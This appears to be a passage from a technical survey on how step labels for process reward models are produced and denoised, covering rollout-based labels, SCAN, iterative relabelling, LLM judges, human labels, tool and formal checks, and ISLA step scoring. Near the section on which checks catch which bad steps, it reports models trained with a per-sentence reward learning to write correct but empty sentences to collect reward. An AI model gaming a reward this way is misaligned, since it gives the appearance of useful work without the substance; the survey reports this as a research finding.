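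Some rollouts ramble only after they have reached the answer. *Part I* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning for reasoning, found that weaker models tend to keep writing aimlessly after a correct answer until they hit the length limit, and still earn full reward from a rule-based check. Counting such a rollout as a success is still reasonable when labelling an earlier step, since the completer reached the answer from that step.

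### SCAN: using the completer's own success rate

Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SCAN*, compared Monte Carlo labels with the human labels in ProcessBench. They had four completers write eight rollouts from each step, and took the first step with no successful rollout as the predicted error. The predicted error comes too early (under-estimation) when the completer fails even from a correct partial solution, and too late (over-estimation) when the completer repairs the real error and fails only after further errors accumulate. For example, a completer might recover from the baker's 26 after step 2 but not after step 3, which builds on it, so the predicted error would be step 3.

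To find out where each kind of miss occurs, Ding and colleagues measured the completer's self-confidence on each problem, which is the share of right answers it gives starting from the problem alone, estimated from 16 attempts. Early predictions were concentrated on problems with low self-confidence. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct made most of its late predictions at high self-confidence, where it is good enough to repair mistakes, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's late predictions were more evenly spread. Labels were cleanest at high self-confidence. The misses there tended to be late, and small misses were more common than large ones.

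SCAN therefore concentrates on problems the completer usually solves. Ding and colleagues sampled 64 or 128 solutions to each of 7,500 MATH problems and used the same samples to calculate self-confidence. On high-confidence problems, they treated every step of a solution with the right answer as correct. They ran rollouts only on solutions with a wrong answer, starting at the first step and stopping when all eight rollouts failed. They report using 6% as much inference compute as ordinary Monte Carlo labelling.

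The training labels then come from this rule:

$$\hat{y}_t = \begin{cases}\min\left(c_t / SC,\; 1\right) & \text{if } t_{\text{pred}} - t \le d\\ \mathbb{1}[c_t > 0] & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $c_t$ is the share of successful rollouts from step $t$, $SC$ is the self-confidence, $t_{\text{pred}}$ is the predicted error and $d$ is a tolerance, which Ding and colleagues set to 2. Steps close to the predicted error get soft labels, and earlier steps keep hard ones. With a self-confidence of 0.8 and an invented five-step solution, the rule gives:

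| Step | Successful rollouts | Ordinary hard label | SCAN label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 of 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 of 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 of 8 | 1 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 1 of 8 | 1 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 |

If the real error is in step 3, ordinary hard labels would train the PRM to score steps 3 and 4 as fully correct, whereas SCAN treats both labels as uncertain.

Dividing by self-confidence makes labels from different completers comparable. A strong completer might solve a problem 90% of the time from the start and 72% of the time from a certain step. A weaker one might solve it 50% of the time from the start and 40% of the time from the same step. The step's label is 0.8 in both cases.

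The division also resolves part of the ambiguity in the K = 8 example. A 10% success rate becomes 0.13 on a problem the completer normally solves 80% of the time, but 1 on a problem it normally solves 10% of the time. The division still can't distinguish a wrong step from a sound one if both have a 10% success rate on the same hard problem. SCAN avoids most such cases by leaving out low-confidence problems.

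Ding and colleagues used ProcessBench as a stand-in for the training data and found that the share of noisy examples fell from 56.2% to 19.1% with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the completer and from 51.8% to 29.4% with Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct.

The SCAN paper also reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct scored 19.9 F1 on ProcessBench when it was only prompted to find errors, and 59.1 after it was trained as a PRM on 197,000 SCAN examples. The 39.2-point gain therefore includes the effect of PRM training itself. A fairer test compares two PRMs, each trained on 100,000 examples with additional supervision from the larger model QwQ-32B. The one without denoising scored 52.5 and the one with it scored 60.8, a gain of 8.3 points.

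The SCAN-trained PRM is also weak on hard problems, which the average doesn't show. On OlympiadBench, it located 44.2% of the errors but accepted only 47.8% of the correct solutions. A PRM trained on the human labels of PRM800K located 35.7% of the errors and accepted 87.3% of the correct solutions, which gave it the higher F1 (50.7 against 45.9). The shortage of hard problems in SCAN's training data may be one reason.

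SCAN also misses wrong steps in solutions that reach the right answer, as Ding and colleagues acknowledge, because it never runs rollouts on those solutions. Choosing high-confidence problems makes such cases rarer but doesn't eliminate them.

### Noise-aware iterative training

Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, first try to remove false positives, then use the PRM to revise its own training labels. They started with 128,000 solutions containing about a million steps and gave each step a hard label from eight rollouts by Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct.

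A second language model then reads each successful rollout and judges whether it reached the right answer by correcting the step under test. If so, the rollout counts as a failure for that step. For example, a rollout might follow 36 − 20 = 26 with "Wait, 36 − 20 is 16" and reach the correct answer of 4 bags, which is evidence against the step. If the judge caught 80% of such corrections in the earlier example, the wrong step's apparent success rate would fall from 10% to 2%, and its chance of a positive label from 57% to 15%.

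The filter can turn a positive label into a negative one but never the reverse, so it can't correct false negatives, and a mistaken judge can add new ones. It may also miss a rollout that uses 16 without mentioning the earlier 26.

Xie and colleagues checked the labels against human ones on part of PRM800K, using accuracy and the F1 score for individual steps:

| Completer | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | F1 before | F1 after |
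|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.610 | 0.682 | 0.521 | 0.685 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 0.665 | 0.693 | 0.671 | 0.729 |

The improvement is much smaller for the second completer, which labelled the training data. After filtering, about 31% of its labels still disagreed with the human ones. Some of that disagreement may come from errors in the human labels, since *Checking the Checkers* cites a finding that about 20% of PRM800K labels are wrong.

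Before filtering, a 1.5-billion-parameter completer specialized in mathematics produced better labels than the general-purpose 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, with an F1 of 0.698 compared with 0.549.

For the second stage, Xie and colleagues trained a PRM on the filtered labels and had it score every training step. Where its score $r$ differed from the current label $\tilde{y}$ by more than a threshold $\delta$, the score replaced the label:

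$$\tilde{y}_{\text{new}} = \begin{cases} r & \text{if } |r - \tilde{y}| > \delta\\ \tilde{y} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

They then trained again on the revised labels, repeating the process three times with thresholds of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. A step with label 0 and score 0.85 would get the label 0.85 in the first round. A step with label 1 and score 0.75 would keep its label in the first round but lose it in the second if its score stayed the same.

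Average ProcessBench F1 rose at each stage for both sizes of PRM:

| Training labels | 1.5-billion-parameter PRM | 7-billion-parameter PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Monte Carlo | 26.0 | 30.4 |
| After filtering out self-corrections | 32.4 | 44.3 |
| After iterative relabelling | 39.0 | 57.4 |

The filter's 13.9-point gain on the larger PRM is good evidence that rollouts which correct the step make the PRM substantially worse. The 13.1-point gain from relabelling is harder to interpret, because Xie and colleagues do not report a PRM trained for the same number of rounds on unchanged labels. Ding and colleagues found that repeated passes over synthetic labels led to rapid overfitting, which makes it less likely that extra training alone explains the gain.

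Xie and colleagues also describe two individual solutions. One contains the false claim that 481 is prime (it is 13 × 37). The PRM trained on ordinary labels scored that step 88.9 out of 100. The score fell to 42.6 after filtering and 35.8 after relabelling. In the other solution, the ordinary PRM scored a correct conversion from base 3 at only 40.3. The score rose to 90.6 after filtering and was 89.1 after relabelling, so this case is not evidence that relabelling helps.

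### When disagreement points to a bad label

The relabelling stage assumes that when the PRM strongly disagrees with a label, the label is more likely to be wrong than the PRM. Xie and colleagues justify this by saying that little noise remains after filtering, but in their own measurements only about 69% of the filtered labels matched the human ones.

Low label noise would also be the wrong justification for changing labels that the PRM disagrees with. When the PRM's score, treated as a yes-or-no verdict, disagrees with a label, exactly one of them is right, and the label is more likely to be wrong only if the PRM is more accurate than the labels. Assuming independent errors, if 69% of labels and 80% of PRM verdicts are right, the label is wrong in 64% of disagreements. If 95% of labels are right and the PRM's accuracy is still 80%, the label is wrong in only 17%. Cleaner labels therefore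 make disagreement a weaker reason to change them, unless the PRM improves as well.

A PRM can become more accurate than its labels when the label errors are scattered, because training averages over many similar steps. If 20% of sound subtraction steps are labelled 0 by chance, a PRM that can't distinguish them from the other sound subtraction steps will score them all near 0.8. The first round of relabelling then raises the false zeros to 0.8 and leaves the correct labels unchanged.

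The same process reinforces an error when most labels for a recognizable kind of step are wrong. Suppose the completer silently corrects subtraction slips in 18% of its rollouts. With K = 8, about 80% of those slips get the label 1. The PRM learns to score slips near 0.8, and the first round replaces the 20% of labels that were correctly 0 with 0.8. This raises the average label for a slip to 0.96, so the next PRM will tend to score slips even higher.

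Off-topic remarks carry the same risk, because they rarely stop the completer from reaching the answer. Sound steps with a success rate below about 8% also carry it, because they get more negative labels than positive ones. Relabelling could therefore teach the PRM to reject valid but difficult steps.

The falling threshold adds to the danger because, at 0.1, a PRM score of 0.89 is enough to replace a label of 1, although the two largely agree. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) describes a stricter rule for its pseudo-label baseline, which applies to unlabelled steps. A step gets a positive label if the PRM scores it at least 0.9, a negative label if the score is at most 0.1, and no label otherwise. This would leave out the slips scored at 0.8, but it would still mislabel steps that the PRM wrongly scores close to 0 or 1.

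The higher ProcessBench score suggests that the replacements did more good than harm. A direct test would compare the replacement labels with human ones, separately for easy and hard problems. Xie and colleagues checked label quality only for the filtering stage.

### Positives with few successful rollouts

A hard label is the same whether one rollout succeeds or sixteen do. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* that positive labels based on few successful rollouts are the least reliable. They studied PRMs for problems that include images, using a dataset of 565,000 solutions with 16 rollouts per step.

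They call a positive label unreliable if $r$, the unknown success rate of a single rollout, is below some threshold, and calculate how likely that is given the number of successes. If the threshold is 25% and all success rates are equally likely beforehand, a positive label based on one success in 16 rollouts has a 95% chance of being unreliable. The chance is 43% with four successes and 1% with eight.

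The calculation shows that few successes imply a low success rate, but not that the step is wrong. A sound step in a very hard problem also counts as unreliable under this definition. Li, Huang and colleagues support the link to wrong labels with training experiments, not with a check against human labels. They trained the same 8-billion-parameter model on different quarters of the data and measured F1 on VisualProcessBench, which has human step labels:

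| Training data | F1 |
|---|---|
| All solutions | 65.12 |
| Random quarter | 63.37 |
| Quarter with the lowest average success rates | 64.18 |
| Quarter favouring solutions with both positive and negative steps | 64.70 |
| Quarter whose positive steps have the highest success rates | 62.75 |
| Quarter chosen for both mixture and reliability | 65.46 |

The mixed quarter beat the low-success quarter by half a point, even though both had a similar share of negative steps (11.0% and 12.6%). This fits the claim that weak positives are noisier, but the gap is small. Choosing solutions by reliability alone did worse than choosing at random, probably because the most reliable solutions contain few informative mistakes.

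The combined method gives each solution a Balanced-Information Score:

$$\text{BIS} = \left(p(1-p) + \alpha\right)R$$

Here $p$ is the share of positive steps, $R$ is the average success rate of those steps and $\alpha$ is a small constant, 0.05 in the best setting. A solution with five positive steps out of eight and an $R$ of 0.8 scores 0.23. The same mixture with an $R$ of 0.2 scores 0.06. A solution with only positive steps and an $R$ of 0.95 scores 0.05. The score reuses existing rollouts, so computing it takes almost no extra work.

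Li, Huang and colleagues found that relabelling the weak positives as negatives lowered F1 on the full dataset. It fell from 65.12 to 64.26 when a positive label required at least two successful completions, and to 63.02 when it required three. Soft labels gave 61.54. The researchers conclude that steps with low success counts include both noisy positives and sound steps in hard problems, so it is better to use fewer of these solutions than to reverse their labels.

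A later method keeps the count of successful completions as the training target. In *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the PRM predicts a success probability and how certain that prediction is. Its loss is the negative log-probability of the observed number of successes, so a prediction far from the observed success rate is penalized more when it is confident. The method improved selection among sampled solutions but left step-level error detection about the same. It accounts for the randomness of 16 rollouts, but a wrong step and a sound one with the same success rate still produce the same counts on average.

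## Labelling steps with judges, people and formal checkers

Rollouts label a step by what happens after it, without needing to examine the step itself. Alternatively, a language model or a person can read the step, or software can check it against the rules of arithmetic, logic or a programming language. These methods differ in cost and in the kinds of bad steps they can detect.

### Language models as judges

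A judge is a language model that reads the problem and the solution and gives a verdict on each step. It can detect a step that contradicts the problem even when the final answer is right. But the judge also generates its verdicts as text, so it can hallucinate them.

In an example from *GroundedPRM* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a solution adds the quiz scores 50, 80, 80, 60, 40, 90, 100, 70 and 60 and gets 570. The correct total is 630, and 570 is the total without the last score. GPT-4o, acting as judge, wrote out the whole sum, repeated the wrong total and accepted the step.

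Judges tend to be too lenient. On the Omni-MATH problems in ProcessBench, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct accepted 90.9% of the correct solutions but located the first error in only 36.6% of the flawed ones. Newer models locate the first error much more often. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (Chi and Wang, 2026) tested judges on 100 synthetic logical arguments whose first error was known. GPT-4o found it in 16% of them, GPT-5 in about 58% and Gemini 3.1 in about 83%.

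Another remedy is to verify each step many times independently. *ScalePRM* (2025) combines the results into one label, without using the reference answer. A PRM trained on these labels scored 67.5 F1 on ProcessBench, against 66.4 for a PRM whose labels relied on reference answers. Repetition averages out random errors, but if the judge mislabels a step nine times out of ten, the majority verdict will almost always be wrong.

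### Monte Carlo, judge and human labels compared

In January 2025, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, of Alibaba's Qwen team, compared PRMs trained on all three kinds of label. The Monte Carlo and judge labels covered the same 860,000 solutions, so only the labels differed. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, analysed each paragraph in turn and stopped at the first error. The human labels came from PRM800K. The PRMs' F1 scores on ProcessBench were:

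| Label source | Training samples | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 860,000 | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| Judge | 860,000 | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| Human | 264,000 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

The PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels was the best on grade-school problems and by far the worst on Olympiad problems. On OlympiadBench, it accepted only 41.3% of the correct solutions, which is consistent with rollouts often failing from sound steps when a problem is hard. The judge-trained PRM accepted 97.1% of the correct solutions but located only 24.7% of the errors, so it seems to have learned the judge's tendency to accept wrong steps.

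Training on human labels gave the best results with less than a third of the data, and the benefit carried over to Olympiad problems even though PRM800K contains only MATH problems. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels, because PRM800K also has different solutions, many of which were selected because they were convincing but wrong.

Human labels have errors too. Pisano and Navigli (2026), in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, infer that up to 25% of PRM800K's final labels may be wrong because the pass mark for its labellers was 75%. However, the pass mark does not measure the error rate in the final labels.

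How trainers convert human labels also matters. The Qwen team's PRM treated "neutral" steps as correct. Pisano and Navigli kept all three levels and trained the same base model to predict a number, which raised the average F1 from 56.5 to 60.6. Their PRM also accepted only 56.0% of the correct OlympiadBench solutions, compared with 87.3% for the Qwen PRM. Since both the labels and the loss changed, the gain may not come from the neutral level alone.

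The Qwen team also used the PRMs to choose the best of eight solutions, and the order reversed. Average accuracy over seven benchmarks was 65.9% with Monte Carlo labels, 65.3% with judge labels and 64.9% with human labels. A plain majority vote over the eight answers beat all three, at 66.2%. The team attributes this to the scoring, which counts any solution with the right answer as correct even if it contains a wrong step, so a PRM that correctly rejects such a solution can lose points. Small differences in best-of-eight accuracy are therefore poor evidence about the quality of step labels.

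### Consensus filtering and the discarded 60%

The Qwen team then combined the two automatic methods, keeping a solution only if the judge and the rollouts agreed on where the first error was or that there was none. This left about 40% of the 860,000 samples. A PRM trained on these roughly matched the judge-trained PRM on ProcessBench and clearly beat the one trained on unfiltered Monte Carlo labels.

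In a larger run, the filter kept 1.5 million of 3 million samples. The team's released 7-billion-parameter PRM, built with the same kind of filter, scored 73.5 on ProcessBench, while the judge that had checked its training data scored 61.2. The PRM outperformed the judge possibly because comparison with the rollouts removed many of the judge's mistakes.

The team gives no breakdown of the discarded samples, but hard problems were probably overrepresented among them. If all eight rollouts from a correct step in an Olympiad problem fail but the judge accepts the step, the two methods disagree and the filter drops the entire solution, including its correct labels. The filter also drops a solution if the rollouts detect a real error that the judge misses. If the judge performed as it did on ProcessBench, at most 37% of flawed solutions at Omni-MATH level could pass the filter with the right error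 location, compared with 63% at GSM8K level.

Despite any such loss, the released PRM did well on hard problems, scoring 66.3 on Omni-MATH against 44.3 for the PRM trained on human labels. Either enough solutions to hard problems remained after filtering, or the PRM generalized from easier ones. Comparing PRMs trained on the filtered data and on an equally large sample with the original mix of difficulty would show whether the filter hurts performance.

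The filter can't remove an error that both methods make. Rollouts tend to give the true remark about rye flour a positive label, and the remark would probably keep it, because the judge is prompted to check only whether each paragraph is "logically and mathematically valid".

Wrong steps in solutions with the right answer could survive in the same way, but the judge seems to help here. ProcessBench has 259 such solutions to Omni-MATH problems. The released PRM located the error in 56.0% of them, compared with 28.2% for the PRM trained on human labels and 1.2% for a PRM trained on the Math-Shepherd data.

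### Checking steps with Wolfram Alpha

GroundedPRM takes the calculation away from the language model. A tree search proposes three next steps at a time and continues from a promising one to a final answer. For each intermediate step, the system sends a query to Wolfram Alpha, a program that solves equations and checks whether expressions are equal. The reply yields a verdict $v_i$, which is 1 if the step passes and −1 if it fails. Zhang, Wu and colleagues combine this verdict with those on the later steps and with the final answer:

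$$Q_i = v_i + \frac{1}{T-1-i}\sum_{j=i+1}^{T-1} d_j v_j + \beta F$$

Here $T$ is the number of steps, $F$ is 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for an incorrect one, $d_j$ weights the later steps and $\beta$ sets how much the final answer counts. The sign of the combined reward becomes the training label.

This formula brings back some of the noise of rollouts. In the baker's faulty solution, the tool confirms 3 × 12 = 36 but rejects 36 − 20 = 26, and the final answer is wrong. With $d_j$ set to 1, the correct first step gets 1 − 1 − β = −β, which is negative. A successful continuation from the same step can outweigh this result, so the label depends on how many continuations the search tries and how they turn out.

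The dataset has about 40,000 samples from MATH problems. The PRM trained on it scored 39.7 on ProcessBench. The best of the other automatically labelled PRMs in the paper's comparison scored 31.5, but the comparison leaves out the Qwen team's PRM, which scored 73.5. With the same base model and equal amounts of data, a PRM trained on GroundedPRM's labels scored 35.0 at 10,000 samples, compared with 25.9 for one trained on PRM800K's labels. At 40,000 samples the gap was only 39.7 to 39.0. Tool checks therefore look most useful when data is scarce.

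Using only the tool's verdicts gave a score of 35.0, and using only final answers gave 1.7. Ordinary Monte Carlo labels produce scores of 29 to 40, so the 1.7 probably reflects a problem with this setup and is weak evidence about final-answer labels in general.

The tool's usefulness also depends on the query and on how the reply is read. In one case, a solution wrote 168 as 2³ × 7, leaving out the factor 3, and gave 252 as the greatest common factor of 180 and 168. The tool-only version accepted the step. Wolfram Alpha can calculate that 2³ × 7 is 56, so the error probably came from the query or the reading of the reply. A language model reads the reply and writes the final verdict, so the label still depends partly on the model's judgement. The filter also discards solutions that the tool can't verify, so arguments with little calculation are probably rare in the data.

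*Neuro-symbolic PRM* (2026) uses a symbolic verifier to remove calculation and syntax errors, and trains the PRM to catch the errors that remain. GPT-5.2 creates training examples by rewriting a correct step so that the mathematics remains valid but the step is wrong in context. For the baker, such a step might be "36 + 20 = 56 rolls are left." Classifying these examples correctly depends on the step's meaning, but their labels again depend on a judge.

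### Labels from planning problems

In a planning problem, software can determine exactly how good each step is. The problem specifies a starting state, a goal and the actions allowed in each state. Pisano and Navigli generated 14,714 such problems in 11 domains, including the Tower of Hanoi and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. At each point, their program tried random actions and used a planner that always finds a shortest solution to grade them. Templates then turned the actions into English sentences. The grades, with examples added here, are:

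| Grade | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The action is impossible | Loading a car that is at another port |
| 0.25 | The goal becomes unreachable | Pushing a box into a corner away from its target |
| 0.5 | The best plan must return to an earlier state | Sailing off without the waiting car |
| 0.75 | The action works but isn't part of any shortest plan | Taking a longer route |
| 1 | The action is part of a shortest plan | Loading the right car |

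The method produced 984,974 graded steps without language-model rollouts. Because the steps sound mechanical, Pisano and Navigli mainly added them to existing data. The added steps raised the ProcessBench average from 30.4 to 44.0 for a PRM trained on Math-Shepherd data and from 60.6 to 62.9 for one trained on PRM800K. The average for the Qwen team's released PRM rose only from 73.5 to 73.6.

The reported average gain of 13.4% is relative and comes mostly from the Math-Shepherd case. Precise labels from another field can therefore compensate for poor mathematical labels, but they do little to improve an already good PRM on mathematics. The strong PRM did improve on the non-mathematical subjects of the MR-Ben benchmark, from 28.2 to 31.8.

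The grades distinguish useful steps from legal but wasteful ones, which a correct-or-incorrect label can't do. But templates never produce broken formulas or sudden changes of subject, so a PRM can't learn about them from this data.

### Errors inserted into a verified argument

Formal logic also allows exact labels. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025) uses formal verification tools to label the steps that language models write in logic and theorem-proving tasks. Chi and Wang instead put the errors in themselves, so they know where each one is:

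1. A program builds a chain of logical steps and a symbolic prover confirms each one.
2. The program changes one intermediate step, for example by treating "A or B but not both" as "A or B or both".
3. The prover checks that the changed conclusion doesn't follow from the earlier steps. If it does follow, the program discards the example. For errors of structure, such as circular reasoning, the program checks the order and direction of the steps instead.
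4. The prover recalculates the later steps as if the changed one were true.
5. The system translates both chains into English, using the same names and background story.

The shared wording leaves the PRM few differences to learn from except the error. The recalculation keeps the flawed chain coherent after the error, as in the last step of the baker's faulty solution.

In one example, about a baker called Monkey Buns, the flawed chain concludes that baking brings him joy before establishing that he makes animal-shaped pastries, which the argument requires. Monte Carlo labelling would probably accept this step because the conclusion is true and the chain still ends at the right answer, but the inserted-error method labels it wrong.

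The training set has 20,000 examples covering 11 types of error. When the trained PRM chose among eight solutions to logic problems, average accuracy rose from 52.8% to 59.1% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 56.7% to 61.5% for Qwen-2.5-7B. The best alternative PRMs reached 57.5% and 61.0%, so the advantage over them is small. On ProcessBench, the Llama model's score rose from 4.1 to 19.2, which is still very low, so the method's precise labels transfer only weakly to mathematics. The prover checks only the symbolic chain, so a translation error could still introduce a false statement.

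### Correcting labels with unit tests

Unit tests reliably check finished programs by running them on known inputs and comparing the outputs with the expected ones. Unfinished programs are harder to label. *DreamPRM-Code* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) has the model write its main function first and its helper functions afterwards, and treats each function as a step. The first step may then be good code that crashes if run, because it calls functions that don't exist yet.

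They start with Monte Carlo labels for the partial programs and use the test results for finished programs to correct them. The method treats the noisy labels $Y$ as numbers that training can change:

$$\min_{Y}\ \mathcal{L}\left(f_{\theta^*(Y)}(X_{\text{meta}}),\,Y_{\text{meta}}\right)\quad\text{where}\quad \theta^*(Y)=\arg\min_{\theta}\mathcal{L}\left(f_\theta(X),\,Y\right)$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the PRM, $X$ the partial programs, $X_{\text{meta}}$ the finished programs and $Y_{\text{meta}}$ their test results. The PRM takes a training step on the current labels, then predicts which finished programs pass their tests. The method adjusts each label in the direction that would have improved those predictions, then repeats both steps. This is meta-learning, in which one learning process tunes the inputs of another.

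The training data came from 601 programming problems. On 131 newer problems, choosing among four programs written by OpenAI's o4-mini raised the success rate from 77.1% to 80.9%. The same PRM without label correction reached 80.2%, a difference of one problem, which is almost no evidence that the correction works. *FunPRM* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2026), a fuller version of the work, reports gains with more models but the same 0.7-point difference for the correction.

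The method is also limited in principle because it favours labels that help the PRM predict the test results of finished programs, and those labels may not be the true labels of the parts. For example, a useless but harmless function doesn't make any test fail, so the test results give little reason to lower its label.

### Which bad steps each check can catch

A parser, which checks only whether text follows the rules of a formal language, detects the missing parenthesis in `print(36 - 20` instantly and at almost no cost. It can't detect a wrong number. The same kind of gap appears with each automatic check when applied to the baker problem:

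| Second step | Parser | Calculation tool | Judge asked about validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 − ) } = | catches it | usually can't evaluate it | usually catches it |
| 36 − 20 = 26 rolls are left. | misses it | catches it | usually catches it |
| 36 + 20 = 56 rolls are left. | misses it | misses it | usually catches it |
| Six rolls burned, so 16 − 6 = 10 are left. | misses it | misses it | catches it if it compares the step with the problem |
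| Rye flour absorbs more water than wheat flour. | misses it | misses it | likely to miss it |

The remark about flour passes because it is true. People can catch it if their instructions tell them to reject irrelevant text, as the PRM800K instructions did. A judge could receive the same instruction, although relevance is harder to check than arithmetic. A remark that looks irrelevant may be needed five steps later.

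Models can learn to exploit this gap. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) trained small reasoning models with a reward of 1 for each sentence that agreed with the supplied text and −1 for each that didn't. The models began to write correct sentences that added no information, so the paper added a penalty for such steps. Chi and Wang include a similar signal in their training data, where 1,185 of the 20,000 inserted errors are valid steps that only repeat an established conclusion.

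## Choosing steps by how unlikely the model finds them

Labelling usually produces more steps than training needs, including many from which the model would learn nothing new. One way to choose among them is to favour steps to which the model assigns low probability, since it has little to learn from steps it can already predict. But the model also assigns low probability to garbled text, so this rule can select the worst text in the dataset. Zhao, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Step Pruning*, encountered this problem with a method called ISLA and added a partial remedy.

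### How ISLA builds its pairs

ISLA takes its preferred steps from reference solutions and its rejected steps from a model. Zhao and colleagues argue that pairs built entirely from a model's own samples come mostly from easy problems. When they sampled 16 answers to each question in the Step-DPO data, the model solved about 76% of the questions at least half the time.

The reference solutions come from *DeepMath-103K* (He, Liang and colleagues, 2025), a dataset of about 103,000 problems drawn largely from an online mathematics forum. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, wrote three solutions to each problem. *DeepMath-103K* includes a problem only if all three solutions gave the same final answer and that answer matched the original solution, where one existed. The paper describes no check of the individual steps. Each gold step in ISLA therefore comes from a model-written solution whose final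 answer passed this agreement test.

Zhao and colleagues turned these solutions into training pairs as follows:

1. They kept about 10,000 problems that Qwen2.5-7B failed in all eight attempts.
2. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, split the solutions into steps.
3. For each gold step, a model received the problem and the gold steps before it, with the question "What is the next step?" Its reply became the rejected step.
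4. They scored every gold step and trained on the pairs with the highest scores.

Keeping only the problems that the model fails raises the share with wrong reference answers, because the model appears to fail those problems even when it solves them correctly. Suppose 10 of 1,000 problems have wrong reference answers, and the model is marked wrong on all eight attempts at those 10 and at 200 of the others. The share of wrong references then rises from 1% to about 5%.

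Nobody checks the rejected steps, and they don't affect the score. If the gold step scores well, its pair enters the training set even when the rejected step is correct or garbled.

### Relative accuracy

The first part of the score is relative accuracy, which measures how much a step improves the model's chance of reaching the right final answer:

$$\text{ReAcc}(s_i) = \text{Acc}(x, s_{\le i}) - \text{Acc}(x, s_{<i})$$

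Here $x$ is the problem, $s_{<i}$ is the gold steps before step $i$, and $s_{\le i}$ is those steps plus step $i$. Each accuracy is in effect a soft Monte Carlo label. If 4 of 16 completions succeed without the step and 10 of 16 succeed with it, the relative accuracy is 0.375.

Zhao and colleagues derive relative accuracy from information gain, the reduction in uncertainty about the final answer. But a step that makes the model certain of a wrong answer has a high information gain and a negative relative accuracy, so relative accuracy is the better guide to which steps training should reward.

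Relative accuracy also handles irrelevant text better than a hard Monte Carlo label does. The remark about rye flour gets a positive hard label, but its relative accuracy is close to zero, because the model could solve the baker's problem just as well without it.

However, the measure can reward a wrong step if the reference answer is wrong. The step that introduces the error makes the model more likely to reach that answer, so the step's relative accuracy is high.

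Sampling error is a more general problem. With 16 completions before the step and 16 after it, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{16}}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the true success rates. This reaches 0.18 when both rates are 50%. Zhao and colleagues used 16 responses per partial solution in their analysis of training difficulty. *Efficient Reasoning via Constrained Optimization in Latent Space* (2026) estimates the same difference from 10 samples on each side, for which the error can reach 0.22.

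These errors are large compared with a typical gain. The gains along a solution add up to the accuracy after the last step minus the accuracy before the first. If a model starts near 0% and ends near 100%, the gains sum to about 1, so the average gain in a ten-step solution is only about 0.1. Ten steps also require 11 sets of completions, or 176 completions per problem. The next section discusses a score that takes less compute and uses the probability of the reference answer instead of counting successes.

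### Combining accuracy with surprise

The second part of the score is the negative of the gold step's average log-probability, called the step's surprise here. The correct subtraction in the baker's solution has a surprise of 0.10, and the broken string `36 − ) } =` has one of 3.61.

Zhao and colleagues use surprise as a substitute for entropy because it takes less computation. Entropy measures how uncertain the model is before it sees each token, and it is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. They found a correlation of 0.90 between the two measures on 6,000 steps.

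That correlation is good evidence for ordinary steps but weaker evidence for garbled ones. After "36 − 20 =", a model that gives 16 a probability of 0.9 has low entropy. If the gold text continues with a stray bracket of probability 0.001, the surprise at that token is 6.9 even though the entropy is low. Surprise overrates such steps, but a few of them would barely affect a correlation over 6,000 steps.

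The two measures together divide steps into four types. The interpretations are those of Zhao and colleagues, with examples added:

| Relative accuracy | Average log-probability | Interpretation | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Difficult and useful, ideal for training | An unexpected substitution that makes an integral solvable |
| High | High | Useful, but the model already handles it with confidence | A routine simplification that avoids a later slip |
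| Low | Low | Difficult but unhelpful, possibly noise or hallucination | 36 − ) } = |
| Low | High | Easy and unhelpful | "Let us continue with the calculation." |

To favour the first type, the original score multiplies the two measures:

$$\text{Score}(s_i) = \text{ReAcc}(s_i) \times \left(-\overline{\log p}(s_i)\right)$$

In principle, multiplying relative accuracy by surprise already excludes noise. A garbled step that doesn't help the model has a true relative accuracy of zero or less, so the product is also zero or less, however surprising the step is. The problem is that relative accuracy is measured with so few samples.

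### How a garbled step gets a high score

Zhao and colleagues found that a small number of extremely unlikely steps dominated the score. They attribute this to noise such as hallucinations, off-topic text and syntax errors. Since the score applies only to gold steps, this noise is in the reference solutions, which the method assumes to be correct. The noise may come from DeepSeek-R1's original text or from the later splitting, but the paper doesn't trace its origin.

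Consider a useless step whose surprise is 5. By chance, the model succeeds in two more of 16 completions with the step than without it, for an apparent gain of 0.125. Compare it with a good step that has a gain of 0.4 and a surprise of 1:

| Step | Relative accuracy | Surprise | Original score | Score with surprise capped at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useless and garbled | 0.125 (chance) | 5 | 0.625 | 0.25 |
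| Useful and moderately difficult | 0.4 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The original score ranks the garbled step first. Clipping the step's surprise at 2, which means replacing any higher value with 2, restores the right order.

Gains of this size are common by chance. If the model's true success rate is 50% both before and after a useless step, the measured gain is at least 0.125 about 30% of the time. At a true rate of 10%, this happens about 18% of the time. Chance also produces negative gains, which put other garbled steps at the bottom of the ranking, but training uses only the top.

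Clipping and extra samples both reduce the problem. For useless steps with a surprise of 5 and a true success rate of 50%, the share that outscores the good step is:

| | 16 completions | 64 completions |
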